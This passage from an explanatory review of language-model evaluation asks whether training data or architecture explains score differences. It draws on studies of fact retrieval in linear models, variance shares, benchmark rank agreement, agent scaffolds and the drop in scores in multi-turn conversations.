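| Birth years, 2,000 unrelated tokens | Above 97 | At most 68.2 |
| Birth years, 4,000 unrelated tokens | 94.6 (with Canon layers) | At most 50.2 |

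Smaller linear models did worse. At 1.3 billion parameters, their accuracy fell as low as 72.5% with 500 unrelated tokens, about a page of text, while transformers of the same size stayed above 99%. A lack of training on long passages can't explain this, because the smaller linear models had trained on passages three or four times as long as those used to train the transformers.

Lack of memory is also an unlikely cause. Jelassi and colleagues show with their copying argument that a fixed memory must eventually run out, but five names and years take up very little space. The memory of an 8-billion-parameter linear model holds about a million numbers in each of its 32 layers. Allen-Zhu suggests that linear models are slow to learn what to keep. The question comes at the end, so they must keep all five facts in memory while processing the unrelated text. A transformer can look back at the facts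 after reading the question.

This is the milder kind of architecture fault because the difficulty is in learning. Replacing the linear model with a transformer trained on the same text removed nearly all of the failures at 500 and 2,000 tokens. This was a very large improvement in one basic skill, though the average score changed little.

The benchmarks' construction made the fault easy to miss. Few items in the 13 benchmarks require finding a fact in a passage, so the average would hide the fault even if every item and gold label were correct. Even a test designed to measure this skill can fail to detect it. In one popular test, a model must find a "special magic number" in a long text. With 500 tokens of text, every model in the study scored at least 99.4%, probably because such an odd sentence stands out more than a birth year does. The fault was partly visible in reading tests with ordinary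 questions, where the Canon transformers scored about 3 points higher than the best linear models.

A test that is too hard can also hide differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years and paired each person with someone new born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of one of the new people without writing out any steps. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, and every model stayed within 5 points of that except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Almost none of the other models had learned this kind of reasoning, so their similar scores don't show that their architectures are equally good at it.

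### How much of the gap comes from recall

*Zoology* (2023) had already traced a difference between architectures to a similar skill, using ordinary text instead of a special test. It compared transformers with gated convolutions, another alternative to attention, which combine earlier tokens in a way that depends less on their content. The models had 70 to 360 million parameters, and each trained on 10 billion tokens from the same collection of text. The transformers predicted the next token better.

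To find the source of this advantage, *Zoology* separated tokens that a model could predict by associative recall from all the others. Associative recall means remembering what followed a word earlier in the same text, such as "Lopez" after "Ana". Tokens predictable by recall accounted for 82% of the gap on average. Each group's share can be calculated because a model's total prediction error is a sum over tokens.

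The gap was largest for the rarest word pairs. A model can learn common pairs in training, but it has to learn rare ones from the text it is reading. This fits Allen-Zhu's finding that linear models did well on stored knowledge and badly on new facts.

Allen-Zhu found that artificial tests revealed differences that ordinary benchmarks had missed. Earlier researchers, however, had found that gated convolutions could solve an artificial version of associative recall perfectly, even though the same kind of model struggled with recall in real text. An artificial test can therefore miss an architecture fault if it is too easy or too unlike real text.

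Neither study rules out the possibility that better data could fix the problem. Allen-Zhu says that linear models might learn to retrieve facts reliably from passages of up to 4,000 tokens if they trained for much longer or on a better mixture of text. An artificial task from Part 4.1 suggests that this would be difficult. The models trained only on examples of looking up and following links. A transformer with Canon layers quickly became nearly perfect, while linear models with Canon layers, trained on the same data, struggled to reach 99% accuracy on chains of only one or two links.

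## Studies that vary both data and architecture

Some researchers have varied both data and architecture in one study, or analysed large collections of scores in which both vary. They often report the percentage of the variation in scores that each factor accounts for. These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers compared, so they do not by themselves settle whether data or architecture matters more.

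### How to calculate a factor's share

In a crossed design, researchers test every architecture with every dataset. In the hypothetical experiment, for example, architecture A scored 60 with the old training data and 85 with the new, and architecture B scored 70 and 88.

The four scores average 75.75, and their squared distances from that average add up to 516.75. The scores with new data average 86.5 and those with old data average 65, so the data move each score 10.75 points from the overall average and account for 4 × 10.75² = 462.25, or 89% of the variance. Architecture B averages 79 and architecture A averages 72.5, so architecture accounts for 4 × 3.25² = 42.25, or 8%. The interaction accounts for the remaining 12.25, or 2%.

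Shares of variance exaggerate the larger effect because they are calculated from squared effects. The average data effect (21.5 points) is about three times the average architecture effect (6.5 points), but its share of the variance is 11 times as large.

Crossed designs quickly become expensive. Five features that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes a common way to save money: training small language models on only a balanced selection of 16 of these combinations. Researchers then can't separate the effect of any one feature from the joint interaction of the other four, so they have to assume that this interaction is small.

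### Model class and corpus size

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) crossed five classes of language model with four amounts of training text, from 1 million to 42 million tokens. The study tested the models on 34 sets of grammar items. One item is "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", or putting "who was" before "kicked", prevents the confusion. A model passes if it gives "found" a higher probability after each change, and if replacing the verb makes less difference when "who was" is present. Guessing would pass about a quarter of all items.

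Architecture had a larger effect on the scores than corpus size did. Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted scores from both factors, then left out each in turn. The AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was −574 without architecture and −581 without corpus size. By the usual interpretation, this gap of 7 makes the version without corpus size about 33 times as well supported as the version without architecture. This is good evidence that architecture improves the predictions more, but it doesn't show by how many points either factor changes the scores.

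The study also provides little evidence about dataset design, because its four corpora varied only in the amount of text. All came from the same collection of newspaper text from the late 1980s, and each contained the smaller ones. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the amount fixed and changed the source, and average scores varied by 17 points.

Some of the effect credited to architecture probably came from training data. One of the best classes, the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), learns to predict words together with the grammatical structure of the sentence. This requires parse trees, which Hu and colleagues produced with an existing parser and gave to no other class. Parse trees are training data, but the analysis counts their effect as part of the architecture effect.

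GPT-2, the only transformer, had a different advantage: Hu and colleagues gave it the list of word pieces from OpenAI's original version. That list came from the original's training corpus, which was over 100 times as large as theirs. Trained on 14 or 42 million tokens, their GPT-2 did about as well as the original, but its grammar scores fell sharply in preliminary tests with whole words instead of word pieces. The borrowed list can't explain the whole result, because architecture still had the larger effect when they left GPT-2 out.

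The models also differed in size. GPT-2 had 124 million parameters with every corpus. The ordinary recurrent network (LSTM) grew with the corpus, from 13 million parameters with the smallest to 88 million with the largest, because a larger corpus has more distinct words and each needs its own parameters.

The choice of performance measure also affects the result. Hu and colleagues reported each model's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word in new text, so lower is better. ON-LSTM is a recurrent network with a built-in bias toward hierarchical structure.

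| Model class | 1 million tokens | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98 | 66 | 59 | 57 |
| ON-LSTM | 72 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| RNNG | 122 | 87 | 71 | 70 |
| GPT-2 | 530 | 183 | 37 | 32 |

GPT-2 had the worst perplexity of the four architectures with the two smaller corpora and the best with the two larger ones. Applying the variance calculation to the logarithms of the perplexities attributes 43% of the variance to corpus size, 11% to architecture and 46% to their interaction. Without GPT-2, the shares are 56%, 38% and 7%. These figures are rough because the vocabulary changed with the corpus, so perplexities are not strictly comparable across corpora. Still, corpus size appeared to matter more than architecture for word prediction, whereas the reverse was true when the same trained models took grammar tests.

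In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) later ran the same grammar tests on models of a single transformer design, RoBERTa, trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. The models trained on the least text did clearly worst, but more text didn't always help after that. One of the three models trained on 100 million words beat all three trained on a billion.

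Two of the models trained on 100 million words had the same architecture but different training settings, and their scores differed by 15 points. Hu and colleagues took each model's settings from the paper that introduced it and tuned them very little, so differences in tuning may explain some of the architecture effect they found.

### Benchmarks that rank the same models differently

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested six modelling approaches on each of 18 splits of four datasets. Three were ordinary networks trained from scratch: a unidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer. The others were two pretrained transformers, T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, a system designed to combine familiar parts in new ways. Programs generated the SCAN and COGS datasets, and people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider. Most of the splits test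 compositional generalization, for example by reserving the longest examples for the test.

Sun and colleagues compared pairs of splits by their concurrence, the correlation between the two splits' rankings of the models. They measured it with Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs that both splits rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The table shows the accuracy of four of the approaches on two splits.

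| Approach | COGS, new combinations (%) | SCAN, longer commands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9 | 14.1 |
| Transformer | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| LSTM, one direction | 21.3 | 15.3 |
| LSTM, both directions | 14.8 | 11.8 |

These four models form six pairs. The splits agree on which model ranks higher in three pairs, such as T5 over the transformer, and disagree in the other three, including the transformer paired with either LSTM. Their concurrence is therefore 0, the average for unrelated rankings.

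Across all 153 pairs of splits, the mean concurrence was 0.22, meaning that two models ranked in the same order on both splits about 61% of the time. Only 10 pairs reached 0.7, which Sun and colleagues counted as high. Repeated runs on the same split with different random seeds had a mean of 0.76, or about 88% agreement, so chance variation explains only a small part of the disagreement between splits.

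Much of the disagreement involves SCAN, which supplied 8 of the 18 splits and so appears in 108 of the 153 pairs. Only 3 of those 108 pairs reached 0.7, compared with 7 of the 45 pairs without SCAN. A selection with fewer SCAN splits would probably have given a higher average.

Two splits of the same dataset agreed slightly more (0.38) than two splits of different datasets made by the same method (0.32). When Sun and colleagues compared only splits that test longer examples, mean agreement was 0.16. The source of the data therefore predicted the ranking only slightly better than the kind of generalization tested. Whether people wrote the data made a larger difference. Mean agreement was 0.54 among splits of the human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, and 0.22 among splits of the synthetic ones, SCAN and COGS.

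These comparisons change the training data along with the test, because each split has its own training set. A model may rank lower on SCAN because the test requires something different or because the model learned less from the training examples. Adding verbs or changing notation raised scores on SCAN and COGS, which suggests that the training examples are part of the reason.

Sun and colleagues also made a narrower change, replacing some words with made-up strings while leaving the structure of the task intact. T5 and BART lost much of their accuracy, while the models trained from scratch didn't. The pretrained models' lead had come partly from having seen the words before, an effect of pretraining data. The new strings also changed the models' ranking. Concurrence between the original and altered versions ranged from 0.54 to 0.69 on GeoQuery and was below 0.3 on SCAN.

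### What a leaderboard's shares measure

Studies that cross a handful of models by hand cover few of the systems that people build. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. They estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the benchmark, the model's architecture, its contributor (roughly, who submitted it) and its deployment type, such as whether developers had tuned it for chat. The table groups the interactions between these factors by whether they involve the benchmark.

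| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1 |
| Contributor | 8.6 |
| Architecture | 4.2 |
| Deployment type | 1.9 |
| Interactions without the benchmark | 12.5 |
| Interactions with the benchmark | 14.8 |
| Unexplained | 15.0 |

The benchmark's 43.1% share mostly reflects differences in difficulty, so it isn't evidence that benchmarks are faulty. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on a hard mathematics exam than on an easy one, the benchmark's share would be large even if both exams were flawless, and both would rank the models identically.

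The interactions with the benchmark are more relevant because they can change which model scores higher. Their share is 14.8%, about half the 27.2% share for differences between models that hold across benchmarks (the sum of the contributor, architecture, deployment and remaining interaction shares). But they include legitimate differences between the skills tested as well as measurement faults. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues also warn against relying on individual interactions, because most combinations of the four factors are rare or missing.

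Architecture's small share is weak evidence that design matters little, because many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few base models and the leaderboard contains few really different designs. The contributor label covers everything that submissions from one source have in common, including training data, computing budget, tuning methods and how well they documented the model, so its 8.6% share can't be attributed to data alone. When the analysis controlled for model size, contributor's share fell to 7.8% and architecture's rose to 6.3%, narrowing the gap to 1.5 percentage points.

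### The software around the model

A current system's score also depends on the software that prompts the model, runs its tools and decides when to stop. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of such software and of model choice. They ran ten reasoning strategies, such as searching through several partial solutions, on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Separately, they ran 12 models with plain prompts. They ran each combination 30 times on each of six tasks.

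Average scores varied more across models (0.23 to 0.76) than across strategies (0.09 to 0.45), but the choice of strategy could still improve or badly hurt the same model's results. The study didn't cross the two factors, so it can't show whether the best strategy for GPT-4.1 Nano would also help a stronger model.

Potatmitis and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the variance in item scores to factors such as the benchmark, the system, the item and their interactions, and the rest remained unexplained. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 1.2% in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. The researchers assigned the variance in a fixed order, so the earlier of two factors received any variation they shared. Order affects credit in the same way for the hypothetical teams that changed data or architecture first.

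A single run can be unreliable even when differences between repeated runs account for only a small share of the variance. That share is small because other sources of variance are much larger, mainly how hard each item is and how well each system suits a particular benchmark or item. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, one of the leading strategies beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs.

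The software around an agent's model is usually called a scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including the airline tasks from τ-bench. For nine of these, they measured how reliably the scores ranked complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, and how reliably the same scores ranked the underlying models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models.

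The two results are compatible because a scaffold's contribution counts as signal in the first case and mostly as noise in the second. A company buying an agent wants to know how the whole system performs, whereas a researcher who wants to credit the model needs to know whether its lead would hold with a different scaffold.

More test items can't fix this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

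M / (M + S/n)

where M is the variance between models, S is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds tested. If M and S are both 2, two scaffolds give at most 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67, and four give at most 0.8. In Hardy, Azam and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by no more than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have gone from 0.148 to 0.153.

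Most of these benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are uncertain. The same problem affects *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which analysed 166 runs of coding agents. It attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing. But 93 models appeared with only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the ten models and ten scaffolds that each appeared in at least two combinations, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's 14%. The model's share was still uncertain, with an interval from 54% to 93%.

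None of these figures is a share for architecture, because the models also differ in size, training data and training objective.

### An interaction that disappeared

Interactions are harder to measure than simple effects because they combine more runs. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28. An interaction compares two such differences, so its standard deviation is 0.4.

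An experiment from the 2026 BabyLM contest shows how a subtle error can make data and architecture appear to interact. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI research system, Qiushi Engine, compared a transformer with a reduced version that lacked some of the attention terms for word position. The system trained both models on 10 million words of text that included either compact restatements or repetitions of the same passages. The benefit of restatement over repetition seemed to depend on the architecture, with an interaction of −0.69 points.

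Both versions used the same random seed, but 53 of the 140 blocks of parameters they shared started with different values. A program draws random numbers in sequence as it builds a model, so leaving out a component changes which numbers the later components receive.

After Qiushi Engine copied the shared parameters from one version to the other, the interaction became +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The reduced architecture still scored lower overall. The correction shows that the earlier, large interaction depended on the starting values, but it doesn't prove that there was no interaction. Many comparisons of architectures rely on a shared seed, and few papers report whether the shared parameters matched.

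Yang and colleagues describe another case, in which restatement raised DeBERTa's average score by 0.39 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 0.69. This apparent interaction between restatement and architecture is larger than the one that vanished. It may be real, but the two configurations could differ in other ways, and convincing evidence would require matched settings and several seeds.

### Why the share depends on the range tested

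Lewontin's warning that shares of variance hold only for the cases sampled applies even to a perfectly run experiment. Suppose architecture A in the hypothetical experiment is replaced with C, which scored 30 on the old data and 50 on the new. Data's share falls from 89% to 19% and architecture's rises from 8% to 81%, because C is so much worse than B. The average benefit of the new data hardly changes, from 21.5 points to 19.

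The size of a measured interaction between data and training settings can depend on which settings researchers include. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports 175 training runs that covered every combination of seven amounts of Arabic text, five learning rates and five values of another setting. The amount of text accounted for 58% of the variance in prediction error, the learning rate for 4%, and their interaction for 37%. The interaction grew as the analysis included more badly chosen learning rates.

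The share of variance attributed to architecture also depends on how many experiments use each architecture. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), a study of collision detection from vehicle cameras, architecture accounted for 94% of the variance in one large set of experiments. When the analysis used ten experiments from each architecture, the share fell to 50%.

Studies of language systems disagree partly because of which datasets and architectures they compare. Hu and colleagues compared very different model classes on text from one source, so they were more likely to find a large effect of architecture. Nezhurina and colleagues used one architecture with nine very different corpora, which made a large effect of data more likely. In the MultiWOZ comparison, correcting the labels raised the eight trackers' mean score by as much as the gap between the best and worst of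 them, but adding one very weak tracker could have made that gap much wider.

Leaderboards come closest to a realistic set of alternatives, since people actually built and submitted the systems on them. But they include little information about the training data, so researchers can't use them to separate its effect from the effects of developers' other choices.

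## A contested case: falling scores in multi-turn conversation

Language models do much worse when a user reveals a request over several messages than when the user sends it all at once. Researchers have blamed this drop on the test, on training and on the way models use their own earlier replies. Most of them used the same set of requests, so their results are easier to compare than usual.

### One request in five messages

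Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split items from existing benchmarks into pieces. One item is an arithmetic problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, although 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model must work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, this information arrives in five messages:

1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
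2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60/12 = 5 hours. A model that answered after the fourth message would divide 60 by 20 and get 3 hours. It would then have to discard that answer when a later message gave the melting rate.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It reveals at most one piece of the request per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a right answer or the pieces run out. Because the model can make several attempts in a conversation but only one when it gets the whole request at once, the conversation should be easier.

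Laban and colleagues prepared 600 requests of six kinds and tested 15 models on them, running each ten times in each condition. As a control, they put all the pieces of a request into a single message as a bulleted list. If splitting a request had lost information or made the wording harder, scores would fall in this condition too. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
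|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in conversation than with the original request. They were about 5% lower with the bulleted list, so the new wording explains little of the drop.

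In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages lowered scores. But neither model did clearly worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting changes the whole answer to Jay's problem. Models therefore seem to have trouble with revising an answer rather than with long exchanges as such.

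### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divided the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They measured a model's aptitude on a request by its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models mostly lose reliability rather than aptitude.

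This conclusion depends partly on the measure. Suppose a model passes all ten runs when a request comes in a single message, but only five in conversation. Its aptitude is still 100, because its best runs still pass, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. On a pass-or-fail task, any result from two to eight passes gives the same two scores. A model could therefore become much worse at a request and seem to have lost only reliability, as long as it still passed at least two runs.

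Random word choice isn't the main source of the unreliability in conversation. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely words, cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, its unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

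Models often answered too early. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, their scores averaged 30.9 when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation. Some requests may both prompt early answers and be harder to get right.

### Objections to the test

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object to how the test was built. They say the pieces of each request came in random order, which can make it incoherent, for example by changing a variable before defining it. They also say models often score near the minimum on captions and summaries even when the request comes in a single message, and that scores on these tasks vary too much to be informative.

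The first objection doesn't match the procedure that Laban and colleagues describe, in which the goal always comes first and the simulated user picks a suitable piece each time. They also wrote the later pieces to make sense in any order. To check this, they shuffled the pieces within a single message and discarded requests whose scores fell by more than 20%. But that check doesn't rule out that order matters in a conversation.

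The second objection barely affects the result. Without captions and summaries, the average drop in the original study is 41% instead of 39%.

Liu and colleagues put the pieces in a logical order, kept the other four tasks and tested three models. They also tried a remedy in which a second model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Original request (%) | One piece per message (%) | With the mediator (%) |
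|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives 92.7% for GPT-5.2 on the original requests, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

Most of the drop remained. The first study also tested GPT-4o-mini, whose average on the same four tasks fell from 86.8% to 50.4%. That is a drop of 36 points, compared with 33 under the new order, so the new order may have reduced the drop by about 3 points. This estimate is uncertain because Liu and colleagues didn't run the same models with both orders, and the two studies differ in other small ways.

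Liu and colleagues attribute the falling scores to models misreading what the user wants. When people leave things out, a model fills the gaps with whatever a typical user would mean. Answering early is reasonable for a model that developers have trained to be helpful. The simulated user also never objects to a wrong answer and just adds another detail, which a model could take as approval. Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can fix this, because the information the model needs isn't in the conversation.

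That argument holds for the early messages but not for the last one. By then the user has supplied every piece of information, and models do well when they get the same pieces as a list. A model may have to guess early on, but it can avoid keeping those guesses after the missing facts arrive.

The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the loss without any change to the model that answers. This is good evidence that the model can still do the tasks, but it doesn't establish why scores fall in multi-turn conversation. The mediator clarifies the request and hides the model's earlier replies, and either could help. It also follows rules drawn from failed conversations with this same simulated user. One rule is that a user who hasn't approved an answer isn't satisfied with it. Such a rule might not suit real people, whose habits often differ from a simulator's.

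### Training models on their own single-message answers

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) changed the training but kept the architecture. They trained five transformers with 3 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that they had split in the same way. They left the original parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters, which modify the effect of the originals without changing how the model's parts connect.

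In the first of two training stages, the models learned from sample conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail until it has enough information. Each sample ended with a correct answer that the model itself had given in response to the bulleted list.

In the second stage, each model received the same problem both as a list and as a conversation. Suppose a model gives "5 hours" a probability of 90% after the list, but gives "5 hours" 40% and "3 hours" 50% after the conversation. Training pushes the conversation probabilities towards the list probabilities, one token at a time, so the model learns from its own behaviour on complete requests.

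Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of the gap that training closed:

recovery = (conversation score after − conversation score before) / (list score before − conversation score before)

For Phi-4 this is (82.4 − 61.2)/(89.4 − 61.2), or 75%. The table shows accuracy on new arithmetic problems.

| Model | List, before training (%) | Conversation, before (%) | Conversation, after (%) | Recovery (%) |
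|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82 |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75 |

This lowered the smallest model's score on the list version by 7.6 points, while the others lost at most 4.4 points. Simply instructing the models to wait for all the information helped little and sometimes made them worse.

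These transformers could learn to handle a split request, so their architecture didn't make the failure inevitable. The result also contradicts the claim that training alone can't close the gap, at least on a test where all the information eventually arrives. As with SCAN, though, a different architecture might have avoided the failure without the extra training.

New data accounted for only part of the improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage used new examples with the ordinary training objective and raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, closing 41% of the gap. The rest of the improvement came in the second stage, which used a different objective.

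The models may also have learned patterns specific to this test, a familiar risk with inoculation by fine-tuning. To check, Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on database queries and software commands, after a short extra round of training on how to give the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B's score on database queries rose from 31.4% to 62.0%, close to the 65.4% it had scored with the list. But some of the gains on the new tasks came from learning the answer format. In conversation, Phi-4 scored 89.0% on software commands after training, well above the 67.3% it had scored with the list before training.

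Chen and colleagues suspect that standard training rewards models for the next reply and not for the outcome of the whole conversation. Testing this would require training a model without that reward from the start. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) also changes the reward, crediting models for correct answers and for abstaining, but it does so to remedy the same failure, and a successful remedy doesn't identify the original cause.

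### The effect of the model's own replies

One of the first study's experiments shows that the earlier conversation can lower scores even when the user repeats everything at the end. After an ordinary split conversation, Laban and colleagues had the user list all the pieces again in a final message. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1% to 76.6%, which was 14 points below the 90.9% it scored when the list was the only message. Since the list contained the same information in both cases, something in the earlier conversation must have caused the difference.

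The model's own earlier replies are an obvious possible cause of the falling scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by replaying 2,973 split conversations with five models. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again.

Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7. That is roughly a seventh of the average gap between whole and split requests, which was about 18.6 points. The effect varied widely across tasks and models. Scores rose by 22.3 points on software commands but fell by 13.3 on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its replies, while the other four models scored higher.

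On tasks with a right answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues replayed 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, with and without the original replies. Removing the replies raised the average score by 36 points more than retrying with them did. They chose conversations in which the model had done badly, so the average benefit across all conversations would be smaller.

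They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the score. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, which inflates that figure. Most single replacements changed nothing, and the harmful replies weren't consistently the most recent ones.

This experiment changed what the model read and kept its parameters and the user's messages fixed. It therefore supports the claim that a model's replies can cause later failures, but not the claim that they explain most of the drop. The fixed user messages are also a limitation, because a real user would respond differently to an assistant that only said "Acknowledged".

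### Conversations with document retrieval

Many assistants look up documents before they answer. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, studied how this affects the drop in multi-turn scores, using 750 questions that require combining several facts. They split each question into clues, such as "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". The clues always came in a logical order, so random ordering can't explain the results.

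Without any documents, the average F1 score of ten models fell from 0.230 to 0.190. (F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the gold label, and 1 is a perfect match.) On a 100-point scale, replacing the original question with clues in a single message accounted for 2.5 points of the 4.0-point loss, and spreading the clues over several messages accounted for the other 1.5. Rewording therefore explained more than half of the drop here, compared with little of the drop in the first study.

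With documents, scores were higher but still fell by an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7%. Averaged over seven retrieval methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points and spreading out the clues raised them by 0.6. The drop from rewording was largest for BM25, which matches keywords. Its score fell by 11.7 points when clues replaced the question, then rose by 5.2 in conversation, where it could search again after each message.

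Conversation itself still hurt performance, but the extra searches hid the effect. When models found all the necessary documents both with the whole question and in conversation, they scored 11.6 points lower in conversation. Handa and Azad also scored each conversation by the model's best answer at any point, which makes the average loss look smaller than if they had scored only the last answer.

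### Results on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the original test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. In the original study, GPT-4o's average over the six tasks fell by about 28 points. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how researchers run the test, which makes comparisons between studies less reliable than comparisons within one.

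A higher score on complete questions doesn't guarantee a smaller drop. Of the ten models that Handa and Azad tested with documents, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest on complete questions but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B ranked fifth and lost 0.7.

Scores also fall when the questions come from real people. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. But follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation may not be the only cause of the drop.

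### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changed the architecture while holding the training fixed. The 15 models in the original study lost between 34% and 50% of their scores, which could be because their architectures share a flaw or because developers train their models in similar ways.

To separate the effects of architecture and training, researchers could train a transformer and a linear model of the same size on the same text, then give one copy of each the extra conversation training. They would test all four models on whole requests, bulleted lists and split conversations. If both architectures had the same gap in scores between whole requests and split conversations, and the extra training closed it in both, architecture would explain little of the failure. If one had a much smaller gap before the extra training, changing the architecture would be a second remedy.

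It is hard to predict which architecture would do better. Allen-Zhu's linear models often lost facts when unrelated text followed them, and in a split conversation the model's own long replies come between the facts. But a model that retains less of its earlier replies might drop a wrong answer more easily.
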